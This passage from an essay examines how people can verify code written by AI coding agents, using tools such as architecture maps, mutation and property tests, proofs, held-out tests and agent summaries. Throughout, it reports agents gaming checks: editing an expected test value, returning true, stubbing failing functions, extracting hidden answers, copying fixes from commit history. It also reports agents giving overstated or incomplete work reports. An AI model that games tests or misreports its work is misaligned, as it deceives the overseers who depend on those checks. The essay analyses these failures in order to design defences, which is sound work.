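For large pull requests, one developer in the interviews had the agent draw a diagram of the data flow to check whether the main parts were in place and properly connected. Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a similar idea into a tool, *Rasoi*, which draws the whole system as a map, with boxes for its parts and arrows for the data and requests that pass between them. After each agent edit, Rasoi draws a new map, compares it with the last one, and colours whatever the agent added, modified or removed, with the totals in a legend.

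The map follows C4, an existing scheme that describes software at four levels. For the shop, the *context* level would show the shop itself and the outside services it uses, such as a payment company. The *container* level would show the website, the order server and the database. The *component* level would show the parts of the order server, such as checkout, tax and refunds. The *code* level would show the functions inside those parts. A developer starts at the top and opens a box to see what is inside. Rasoi includes only the main parts and their explicit connections to keep the map readable.

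Twelve developers used Rasoi for a week on their own projects. The researchers asked them about it every day and interviewed them at the end. Nine were graduate students, two were software engineers, and all twelve used coding agents regularly.

Three of them caught something:

- One had asked for an Android accessibility service to be "more robust". The legend showed −1, and it turned out that the agent had removed a sound that warned users.
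- Another had asked the agent to split a website's code into modules. The map showed no new modules at any level. This developer became suspicious before running the code, and it was indeed broken.
- A third was extending a system that trains and evaluates models. The map revealed that the agent hadn't updated the scripts for loading and evaluation, which explained why training seemed to run but the results barely improved.

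Others used the map to confirm that an edit had stayed within its scope, or to navigate code they had inherited. One used it to decide which parts of a collaborator's large pull request to read closely, which may be the use it suits best.

In the closing survey, ten of the twelve developers agreed that Rasoi made them more confident in their own understanding of the system, and only two agreed that it increased their trust in the agent. Sahni and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to support people's judgement. But the study didn't test whether the developers actually understood their systems better than before.

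The study also had no control group. Each developer worked on a different project, so the map can't be compared with an ordinary diff or an agent's summary, as the researchers acknowledge. A diff would have shown the removed sound in red, and a plain list of changed files might well have shown that there were no new modules. Perhaps the developers would have noticed both without the map, or perhaps they wouldn't have opened the diff at all, in which case the map would be more useful because they did look at it. Nobody checked the projects for harmful edits that the twelve developers missed, so the three they caught in a week could be most of the harmful edits or only a small fraction.

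The other weakness is that Rasoi builds its map from the coding agent's descriptions, not from its own analysis of the code. The agent writes a structured description of the system after each edit, and Rasoi compares the descriptions. The agent can evidently report its own failures, as it did with the modules it had failed to create. But the map omits anything the agent misses or leaves out. In the shop, the edit to `order_tax` adds no component and no connection. If the agent describes the tax component as "calculates the tax on an order" both before and after, Rasoi has no difference to colour.

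## Tests and specifications as evidence that a change works

A map like Rasoi's is only as accurate as the agent's description of the code. A test runs the code itself, so its result doesn't depend on that description. Somebody chooses an input and works out the expected output, and the test compares that with what the program produces. A pass shows that this version of the program gave the expected output for that input, on the machine that ran the test. It doesn't show how the program handles other inputs or whether the expected output was right.

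Suppose the shop's only test of its tax code, older than the agent's change, is this one:

```python
def test_order_tax():
    assert order_tax([Item(tax=0.335)]) == 0.34
```

The agent moved the rounding from each item to the order total. With one item, the total equals the item's amount, so both rules give 0.34 and the test passes. Any other one-item test would pass too. A *coverage* report, which counts the lines that run during the tests, would show 100% for the function because its single line runs.

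### Planting faults

*Mutation testing* measures how well a set of tests catches faults. A tool plants one small fault in a copy of the program, runs the tests, and records whether any of them fails. Then it takes a fresh copy and plants a different fault. The mutation score is the number of faults caught divided by the number planted. Here are five faults planted in the shop's old tax function:

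| Planted fault | One item taxed at 0.335 (should give 0.34) | Three such items (should give 1.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Always return 0 | 0, caught | 0, caught |
| Leave out the rounding | 0.335, caught | 1.005, caught |
| Round down | 0.33, caught | 0.99, caught |
| Count only the first item | 0.34, missed | 0.34, caught |
| Round once, on the total | 0.34, missed | 1.01, caught |

The one-item test catches three of the five faults, a score of 60%. If the shop adds a three-item test, the score rises to 100%. The last fault in the table is the agent's edit.

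The score depends on which faults the tool plants. Most tools make simple mechanical edits, such as changing `>` to `>=`, and might never move the rounding. A test with two items taxed at 0.30 and 0.40 would catch the fault "count only the first item" but miss the agent's edit, because neither amount needs rounding. Mutation testing is also slow because the tests run again for every fault. Some planted faults also don't change what the program does.

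When nobody will read a change in full, though, the planted faults that the tests miss are a useful guide to what still needs checking. Suppose a tool plants faults in an agent's new version of a shop's code, and one of them restores the old rule for rounding tax. The tests still pass, so they evidently don't establish which rule is right. The tool could then ask the shop's owner whether to round tax on each item or on the whole order, and the owner could answer without seeing any code.

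### Five kinds of check

Tests of single examples are the weakest of the common automated checks. This table runs roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What a person must still read | Does it catch the tax edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example test | Right output for the inputs tried | The inputs and expected outputs | Only with the right multi-item order |
| Property-based test | A rule held for many generated inputs | The rule and the range of inputs | Yes, with a suitable rule |
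| Comparison with the old version | Same output as before for the inputs tried | Every difference | Very probably, on real orders |
| Type check | Certain kinds of error cannot occur | The types, and any code exempt from the check | No |
| Machine-checked proof | The code meets its specification for every input | The specification and its assumptions | Yes, if the specification has the old rule |

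In a property-based test, a person writes a rule that should always hold, and a tool tries to break it with random inputs. For the old tax function, one such rule is that two baskets cost the same tax together as apart:

```
order_tax(a + b) == order_tax(a) + order_tax(b)
```

If fractions of a cent are spread evenly, the two rounding rules disagree on a quarter of two-item orders. An example test that uses one two-item order would therefore have a three in four chance of missing the edit, while a hundred random orders would almost certainly expose it. A better rule for the shop might be that a customer who returns every item one at a time gets back exactly what they paid. Testing that rule also runs the refund code, which the diff didn't include.

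Developers can compare the new version of the code with the old one without writing any rule. The shop could run last month's orders, none of which had a discount code, through both versions. Any difference in tax would be a change that nobody asked for. This works well for clean-ups and translations, which shouldn't change behaviour. It can't test the discounts themselves, since the old version had none, and it treats the old version's bugs as correct.

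Type checks are hard to rank because they cover every input but establish little about each one. A type checker can rule out passing a customer's name where the program needs a price. Both versions of `order_tax` take a list of items and return an amount of money, so both pass the type check.

A proof covers every input as well, and can establish much more. A person or a model writes a *specification* in a formal language, and a program called a verifier checks that the code always meets it. The specification for sorting is short, requiring only that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Nobody has to read the sorting code, which may run to hundreds of lines. For `order_tax`, however, the natural specification is "the sum of the rounded tax on each item", which repeats the old code and is no easier to read. An agent that thought the tax should be rounded on the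 total would write that into the specification instead.

Code can also be checked while it runs. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) lists "checked computations" among the main ways to validate agent-written software, alongside tests, proofs and audits. In a checked computation, a small trusted checker examines each result before the rest of the program uses it. For example, the shop could block any refund that would take a customer's total refunds above what they paid. If a mistake in the unread refund code produced such a refund, the check would stop it before the shop lost money.

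### What a proof is a proof of

Proofs used to take too much expert time for most projects. The first verified version of CompCert, a C compiler, took about three person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) describes how one expert directed coding agents to translate CompCert's current core, 149,038 lines, from the proof language Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages and other interventions gave technical direction. The finished theorem establishes that the assembly code behaves as the C program allows. Someone who trusts Lean can read that theorem and the definitions of C and assembly it relies on, without reading the compiler's 21 internal stages.

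Agents can also prove the wrong statement. When separate agents compared the translated theorems with the originals, their first audit found that 1,091 theorem statements had become `True`. Lean accepts a proof of `True` immediately, and the project had built without errors. The audits took 11 broad rounds before the main proof work began. Wang and colleagues also compared the new compiler with the old one on 18,807 programs and found identical intermediate code at all nine stages they examined. They rely on these audits and comparisons, not on a proof, to claim that the translation is faithful.

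In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often programs pass verification when little about their behavior has been checked. They reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on simple exercises. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% contained no claim about what their output should be, so the verifier had checked little more than that the code was well formed and would finish running. Only 1.9% contained a claim that referred to the separate specification.

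The 1.9% figure reflects a strict standard, since a claim can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, and the earlier system did not call for such references. But Vempaty and colleagues' own system does require them, and 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. In one of their examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, and its specification requires only that the result not be negative. The verifier therefore accepts a function that always returns 0.

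*Vero* (2026) tested agents on whole repositories, with 2,705 specifications across 43 projects. The agents sometimes avoided an algorithm that was hard to verify by writing a simpler program that met the same specification. That is fine if the specification covers everything that matters, but if it leaves out speed, an agent can replace a fast algorithm with a slow one and still pass.

Developers can avoid writing a specification by using the existing program as one. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents look for a faster version of a program and a proof that it is equivalent to the original. An equivalent version also keeps the original's bugs.

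It is hard to say how often agents could prove ordinary business code correct. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models given formal specifications produced verified code 82% of the time in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Those models are over a year old, and the CompCert port suggests that newer ones are far better at Lean, although in that port they had existing proofs to follow. For a shop, getting someone to write down rules such as how it rounds tax may be harder than proving that the code follows them.

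### When one agent writes the code and the tests

An agent that builds the discount feature will usually write its tests too. If the agent has misunderstood a rule, the code and the tests will probably contain the same mistake. For example, the code may wrongly round on the total and the new test may expect the result, 1.01, so the wrong code passes its tests without the agent cheating.

Worse, the agent may change tests that were already there. Suppose the shop did have the three-item test. It fails after the tax edit, and the agent, which has instructions to get all the tests passing, makes this change:

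```diff
-    assert order_tax(three_items) == 1.02
+    assert order_tax(three_items) == 1.01
```

The test run is green again, but a single green tick doesn't show whether the agent satisfied the old tests, rewrote them or deleted them. A coding tool should therefore report three groups separately: old tests that pass unchanged, old tests that the agent edited or removed (with the expected values before and after), and new tests the agent wrote. In this case, the second group would have one entry, which would lead a reader straight to the tax edit in a 1,900-line diff.

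Some agents also satisfy a test without doing the task. A function that should check a password can pass a narrow test by always returning `true`. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had so much of this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June that it couldn't settle on a score. METR measures a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depends enormously on how METR scores these attempts:

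| Attempts with detected cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement, but a team that checks only whether the tests pass is in effect using the last row.

The cheating rate was the highest METR had detected in any public model with the same setup. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect the rate, so it may be lower in everyday programming. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR reports that it did not change any conclusions as a result.

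### Tests that the agent can't see or edit

A team can protect its test files by letting the agent read and run them but requiring a person's approval for any edit. The server that runs the tests should take those files from the shared code, not from the agent's copy. This would have stopped the switch from 1.02 to 1.01, but an agent could still write code that handles only the inputs in the tests.

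A *held-out* test is one that the agent can neither see nor edit. Someone writes it from the request, preferably before the agent starts, and stores it outside the project. When the agent submits its work, a separate machine runs the test and reports whether the work passed. Hiding the test's inputs makes it much harder for the agent to pass with code that works only for those inputs.

Keeping such tests hidden is difficult. In some of METR's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. A program that runs in the same place as the tests may be able to read them, so it is safer to run the program separately and send it inputs the way a customer would. An agent that can submit fifty times and gets a detailed error each time will also gradually learn what is in the tests, but if it gets only "failed", it may have no idea what to fix.

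Models may also pass tests by finding an existing fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models solved tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a well-known benchmark, by copying the fix from the project's commit history. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, describes an experiment by Cursor, which also makes coding models. Cursor found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions came from looking up the fix. When Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted web access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score fell by much less than 63%, so the model could apparently solve many of those tasks without looking up the fix.

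Hidden tests still depend on how their writer interprets the request. If a second agent writes them from the same vague request, it may make the same wrong assumption about rounding as the first.

### Passing the tests and being good enough to merge

Some research compares test results with what project maintainers would accept. Much of it uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent gets a problem description and the code from before a human fixed it, and passes if its change passes hidden tests based on that fix.

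For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 agent-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by that figure, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge.

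Maintainers rejected many patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They also found patches that hadn't fixed the problem or had broken other code. These failures matter more when nobody reads the code before it goes live.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can normally respond to comments. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. Newer models have the same trouble on FrontierCode, a benchmark of whether patches are fit to merge. According to AI Beat (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 solved 13.4% of the benchmark's 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% of a larger, easier set.

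Human review was also inconsistent. The maintainers approved only 68% of the patches that their own projects had already accepted, so the verdict on a change depends partly on who reviews it and when.

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never named, so correct solutions that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

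About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed even if every task outside the audit is fine. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an agent-assisted audit marked 27.4% of the 731 tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 34.1%. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, separately audited the whole set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Most of these flaws made the tests too strict. But OpenAI's human reviewers judged that for 9.4% of the tasks, the main problem was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agent-assisted audit put this share at 4.1%.

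Most of these tests came from ordinary pull requests, where a programmer wrote them for one particular solution and a colleague could read the code for anything the tests missed. Without that colleague, the tests also have to catch what the colleague would have caught, which nobody designed them to do. Overly strict tests do harm as well, because a team that keeps seeing good code fail will get used to overriding the failures.

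### Relying on tests in practice

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, had nearly ideal conditions for checking generated code automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of it from Zig to Rust in 11 days. The pull request added over a million lines. Many of Bun's old bugs were memory errors, such as using memory after freeing it, and the Rust compiler rejects most code that could cause them. Bun's large existing test suite was written in TypeScript, so it could run against either version. Two reviewing agents also checked each piece of new code.

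According to the account on Bun's site, 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks ran on Linux, and no tests were skipped or deleted. Sumner himself confirmed that the tests were really running. He had reason to be careful, because when he first told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced the failing functions with empty stubs.

At least 19 faults got past all this, and Bun has since fixed them. In one case, a function call sat inside an assertion, a kind of check that Rust leaves out of the released version, so the debug version worked but the released one skipped the call. In another, an agent had left a placeholder of 64 where the old code had 2,048, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects have more files than that. After the merge, Bun began feeding its parsers random inputs continuously, and 100 billion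 runs led to about 15 more pull requests.

Bun itself measured the test counts and the 19 regressions, and nobody knows how many faults remain. Sumner's remark that "barely anyone noticed" the switch in Claude Code is only an impression. Willison found signs of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code, so Anthropic had shipped it. Anthropic owns Bun and made the model that did the translation, so it has an interest in the project looking successful. Sumner also read a lot of the code, with the old and new versions side by side, so Bun is an example of skimming backed by excellent tests, not of merging unread code.

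StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who can access what, went further. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, gives the rule for one of its teams as "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The team began with ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts such as `return true`. It then wrote *scenarios*, descriptions of what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase as held-out tests. A model judges whether each run through a scenario would satisfy the user:

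```
satisfaction = runs judged satisfactory / all runs
```

The team had agents build imitations of Slack, Jira, Okta and other services that its software connects to, so that it can run thousands of test scenarios an hour without touching the real services.

A high satisfaction score may not rule out rare or subtle faults. In the shop example, a customer who got back 1.02 after paying 1.01 would be satisfied, and the judging model might rate the result as satisfactory. An imitation of Slack may also differ from the real service in a way that matters. McCarthy gives no figures for defects, outages or security problems. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that he visited the team in October 2025 and saw working demos, but a demo can't show how often the product fails. He was also put off by the team's suggested budget of at least $1,000 per engineer per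 day. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no person reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the imitation services, which makes it hard to trace responsibility when something goes wrong.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports on an internal product at OpenAI for which agents wrote everything, including the tests. Three engineers started the project, and in five months it reached about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and few checks can block a merge. The agents open the app in a browser, reproduce a bug, fix it and try again, and they can read the app's logs to check requirements such as starting up in under 800 milliseconds. Automatic checks also enforce the structure of the code, such as which parts may depend on which others.

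Lopopolo doesn't mention held-out tests, so the agents could apparently see and edit the tests that judged their work. He argues that when agents work so fast, mistakes take little effort to correct and waiting wastes a lot of time. This argument is reasonable for an internal product with hundreds of users, but less so for software that moves money, where a correction may come after the money is lost. The team spent every Friday cleaning up poor agent-written code until it handed much of that work to agents.

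The counts of lines and pull requests measure output, and Lopopolo gives no defect rate. The claim that the work took a tenth of the usual time is the team's estimate. Lopopolo also admits that nobody yet knows how coherent a codebase written entirely by agents will remain over several years.

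## Plans, summaries and recordings in place of code

Lopopolo's agents at OpenAI open the app in a browser to check their own work. A tool can record such a session and show it to a person, who sees the new feature working and may never open the diff. Tools can also show the plan an agent wrote before it started, or the summary it wrote when it finished. Looking at any of these takes a few minutes, far less time than reading the invented shop's 1,900 changed lines.

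A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and a summary is the agent's account of what it did. Only screenshots, recordings and logs are observations of the program's behavior, and they cover only the parts that ran.

The plan for adding discount codes to the shop might include the line "update the tax calculation for discounted orders", which the owner would probably approve. The agent's summary might read: "Customers can enter a discount code at checkout. Tax is calculated on the discounted price. All tests pass." Every sentence could be true, yet the summary doesn't mention the new rounding rule. A recording might show a customer buying one item, for which both rounding rules give the same tax. Even a recording of the three-item order would help only a viewer who knew that the tax should be 1.02, not 1.01.

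### How Google Antigravity works

Google built its coding tool Antigravity around plans, summaries and recordings, which it calls *artifacts*. Google (2025) argued in its launch announcement, *Build with Google Antigravity*, that scrolling through an agent's raw tool calls is tedious and that artifacts let developers check the agent's logic "at a glance". In *Google Antigravity*, a first look published that month, Willison (2025) described the task lists, plans and closing reports as Markdown documents that appear as the agent works.

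The tool has changed since then. Irani (2026), in *Getting Started with Antigravity 2.0*, covered the second version in May. Google now describes Antigravity as a family of products, with a standalone app for running several agents at once, a code editor, a command-line tool and a kit for building Antigravity into other software. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* takes the reader through the editor by building a small to-do list website:

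1. The agent writes an implementation plan, which covers the technologies it will use and the changes it proposes. The developer clicks "Proceed" or attaches comments to the plan, as in Google Docs.
2. The agent writes a task list and works through it.
3. The agent writes the code. The developer can open the diffs and comment on them, or click "Accept all" without looking at the details, an option that the tutorial points out.
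4. The agent starts the website, tries adding and updating tasks, and writes a *walkthrough* of what it did to verify the result. The walkthrough may include a screenshot or a browser recording.
5. The developer comments on the walkthrough. In the tutorial, a comment on the screenshot asks for an orange theme instead of a blue one. The agent then changes the code, checks the website again and updates the walkthrough.

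In the standalone app, the code is less prominent. Google's tutorial for the app, which builds a conference website, goes through the plan, the task list, the walkthrough and the finished site before it mentions that anyone who would like to see the code can open the editor.

Comments on a plan let the developer correct a misunderstanding before the agent writes any code. Comments on a screenshot suit anything a person can judge by eye. AI Engineer describes a demonstration in which the agent added a pop-up card to a website that displays random artworks, then supplied a browser recording with a blue circle marking the mouse. For a card like that, a developer would probably learn more from the recording than from the diff. Screenshots and walkthroughs may be enough to validate a colour or a pop-up card, but they aren't enough for a tax rule, so Google's announcement overstates their value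 when it claims that they give "necessary and sufficient context" for validating the agent's work.

A walkthrough also puts the agent's written claims about what it verified next to a browser recording. A reader who has watched one feature work may then believe the agent's claims about features that weren't recorded. The tool could mark which parts the browser captured and which parts the agent wrote.

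A review policy controls whether the agent stops to have its artifacts approved. The policy can make the agent stop every time, never stop, or decide for itself when to stop. Letting the agent decide is risky in a case like the tax edit, because it has no reason to stop if it classifies the edit as routine.

Even a diff can show what the agent claims to have changed rather than what it saved. In *Antigravity bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the tool displayed changes to seven files and reported success after "Accept all", but hadn't written the changes to disk. This is a single unconfirmed report, but a tool can easily avoid the problem by computing its diff from the saved files.

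### Summaries in other tools

Cloud agents from OpenAI and GitHub return a change or a pull request, so the pull request's description can serve as the walkthrough. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that OpenAI's prompting guidance also asks agents to report the commands they ran and the results. Such a report is closer to a log than to Antigravity's screenshots. It suits code with no visual output, such as a tax function, provided the results come from the terminal and the agent hasn't retyped or shortened them.

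*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) counted what projects' instruction files require in a pull request's description. The most common requirement was a test plan or other evidence of verification (27.2%), followed by a summary of the change (17.8%) and screenshots (15.6%).

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of pull request descriptions were empty. An agent that always writes a description improves on this human baseline, as long as readers can rely on the description.

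### How often the reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues checked agents' reports against the logs in SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions from developers who agreed to log their work on public projects. They took 435 reports from 500 randomly chosen sessions. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool output that came before it, and another verified the result. A claim counted as *unfaithful* if the records contradicted it or if it went further than they supported.

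Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports, or 37%. Of those, 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. Most individual claims were sound. The scores for their automatic detector imply that roughly a fifth of the claims it checked were unfaithful.

The researchers studied what goes wrong using a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what it had achieved. The set includes only mistakes that somebody noticed, so less visible kinds may be more common than the figures suggest.

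Many of the reports were based on real work. One agent filtered out all of a code checker's output except the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none), then reported "All clean." Those counts showed only that the checker had run, and a later check found a formatting error. Another agent tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real program. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next try. A third reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the previous version.

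Sorting out such a claim took the user an average of 4.3 further messages (median three) and the agent 12.7 minutes (median 5.6). That much extra work is tolerable when the user notices, but the study can't measure what happens when nobody does.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests by five agents. But they used a rough score based on whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the file types it mentions are among those changed, and whether its language fits the kind of task. In a hand-labelled sample, the score detected only 55% of the mismatched pull requests. It also can't test a claim such as "the plugin starts normally", which may be false even when the description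 fits the diff.

Gong and colleagues then classified 432 pull request descriptions by hand, including some that only partly matched the code. In 45%, the agent claimed changes that it hadn't made, and in 22% it left out significant ones. Projects merged 28% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80% of the others, which may mean that reviewers noticed. But some of the mismatched pull requests may have been unfinished work that nobody would have merged anyway. More than half of them came from GitHub Copilot, and the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and leftover placeholder text.

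Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the records did not support nine of the final reports, all of which claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but the pattern fits what Yang and colleagues found. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output, although the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

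A tool could prevent that last mistake by storing the exact code version with each recording or test result and marking the evidence as out of date after any later edit.

### Finding what a summary leaves out

Yang and colleagues counted problems in agents' claims, so a report could omit an important change and still pass, as the shop's summary would. Omissions may also matter more in large changes, where a summary has to leave most things out. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents describe single commits better than people do, but people are better at summarising a whole pull request. It measured this by how similar the texts were in meaning, which doesn't show that either kind of description was complete.

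To find omissions, a tool can start from the code instead of the agent's account. A program can list every function that differs between the two versions and follow the calls to see which features use it. If the plan had to name the functions that the agent expected to change, the tool could also flag any others. For the shop, part of the list might look like this:

| Changed function | In the approved plan? | Used by |
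|---|---|---|
| `apply_discount` | Yes | Checkout |
| `order_tax` | No | Checkout, invoices |

The agent doesn't control what appears here, so it can't leave `order_tax` out. But if agents often depart from their plans for good reasons, the list of flagged functions will be long and people will start skimming it. An agent could also list `order_tax` in the plan but give only a vague reason. Refunds, where the fault shows up, won't appear in the last column if their code never calls `order_tax`.

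The tool could also run the old and new versions of the code and add a line such as "three-item order: tax was 1.02, now 1.01", which the shop's owner can judge without reading the code.

#### Linking claims to evidence

Yang and colleagues propose that when an agent says work is complete, it should state which version of the code was checked, under what conditions, what record supports the claim, and what remains unchecked. The agent with the plugin would have reported that start-up worked with a stand-in and that it hadn't tried the real program. In the shop's summary, "Tax is calculated on the discounted price" would link to a test and to the lines that do the calculation. A reader who followed the link might notice the rounding, but only by reading the code.

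These links help catch false claims. To catch omissions, the tool also has to list the edits that no claim mentions. That list might include the tax edit. But a model would have to match edits to claims, and it might match the rounding to "Tax is calculated on the discounted price" too.

A model can also check the claims themselves. Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, by giving GPT-6 Astra instructions based on the kinds of mistake they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was just asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector. They recommend the detector as an aid to review, not a replacement, and haven't tested whether it changes anyone's decisions.

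#### Asking for a confession

A tool could also require every summary to end with two lists: unrequested changes and unverified claims. Since agents' admissions were largely reliable in *AgentSWE*, an entry on either list would deserve attention. An empty list would establish very little, because an agent that sees the new rounding as part of the discount feature won't list it as unrequested. Agents can also omit problems they know about. In *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's final report left out four regressions it had recorded in its notes.

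The lists could also become useless if agents learned to list everything as a precaution. Yang and colleagues raise a related concern about training, that rewarding an agent only for avoiding false claims would encourage it to say less. They suggest giving evaluators three reports on the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one too cautious. The evaluators should give all three the same credit for the task but score the faithful one highest as a report.

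### What reviewers ask for

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries what evidence they want before approving a pull request. The researchers recruited participants through public code projects and LinkedIn, and 78% of participants had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests, so the study compares answers from the same person.

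Respondents chose what most often convinces them that they have verified a change enough to approve it. For human-written code, the most common answer was tests covering the risky behaviour, at 41%, but this fell to 24% for AI-written code. Reasoning through the critical cases themselves rose from 29% to 55%. Only 16% chose explanations from the author or prompter, including the pull request's description, for human-written code, and 9% did for AI-written code, a drop that wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

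Respondents also picked the two things they would most like to have at the start of a review:

| Wanted at the start | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Clear statement of intent and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| Minimal reproduction or tests written first | 45.2% | 37.7% |
| Smaller pull requests in stages | 40.2% | 33.5% |
| Benchmarks or measurements | 18.8% | 21.8% |
| Summary of what AI generated and people edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
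| Statement of ownership ("I can explain and maintain this change") | 16.3% | 33.9% |

Intent still ranks first for AI-written code, so plans are useful in review as something to check the code against. The largest increases are for information about where the code came from and who is responsible for it, which neither a walkthrough nor a recording provides. In written comments, some respondents did ask for screenshots, screen recordings and other before-and-after evidence for both human-written and AI-written code. One respondent, who trusted only the code, complained that language models are "over optimistic".

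These are survey answers, and people may be less strict at work. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling code as human-written or AI-written had no statistically supported effect on whether they accepted it. The survey reached people who review code, but someone who has an agent build a website and can't read code might well prefer the recording.

A good description can also direct the reviewer's attention. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) found that stating what kind of feedback the author wants was the best predictor of acceptance and of reviewers' engagement. In its description of the shop's change, the agent could ask, "Should tax be rounded on each item or on the order?", but it would first have to recognise that this was an open question.

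### Matching the evidence to the task and the user

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, argue that an agent should choose what to show based on the task and the user, instead of defaulting to a single format. For a program that processes data, the agent might show a short document on the main steps, including how the program handled missing values. For a web page, it should show the page itself. They cite research suggesting that experienced programmers prefer to inspect the details of the code, while novices rely on explanations and visible results.

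The argument is appealing partly because tests and diffs serve some users so badly, but the position paper doesn't test the idea. The proposal also gives the agent more control over what people see. An agent that treats the shop's change as a new box on the checkout page would choose a screenshot of the box. The list of changed behaviour should therefore accompany whatever evidence the agent picks, and users should be able to ask for other evidence.

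Wang and colleagues leave open how to evaluate a method of verification, how much information people can take in before their judgement suffers, and when an agent should check its own work instead of showing it to someone. They do offer a starting point for evaluation, which is to measure how well people's verdicts agree with the correct ones. If accuracy is the measure of agreement, the formula is:

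```
verifiability = correct verdicts / all verdicts
```

The share of correct decisions is a misleading measure of how well people review changes when most changes are good. Suppose 95 out of 100 changes are right. A person who approves all of them unread scores 95%, while a person who catches all five bad changes but wrongly rejects ten good ones scores only 90%. A study of summaries or recordings should therefore report separately how many bad changes people caught and how many good ones they rejected.

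Wang and colleagues also answer the objection that this research will soon be pointless because AI will take over coding. They expect people to put more of their effort into specifying what they want and evaluating what they get, because many decisions depend on personal taste or on information that only one person has. The shop's rounding rule is one such decision. A better model might be more likely to detect that it had changed the rule, but it would still need the owner to specify which rule the shop uses, unless somebody had written it down.

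## Records of which agent wrote what, and why

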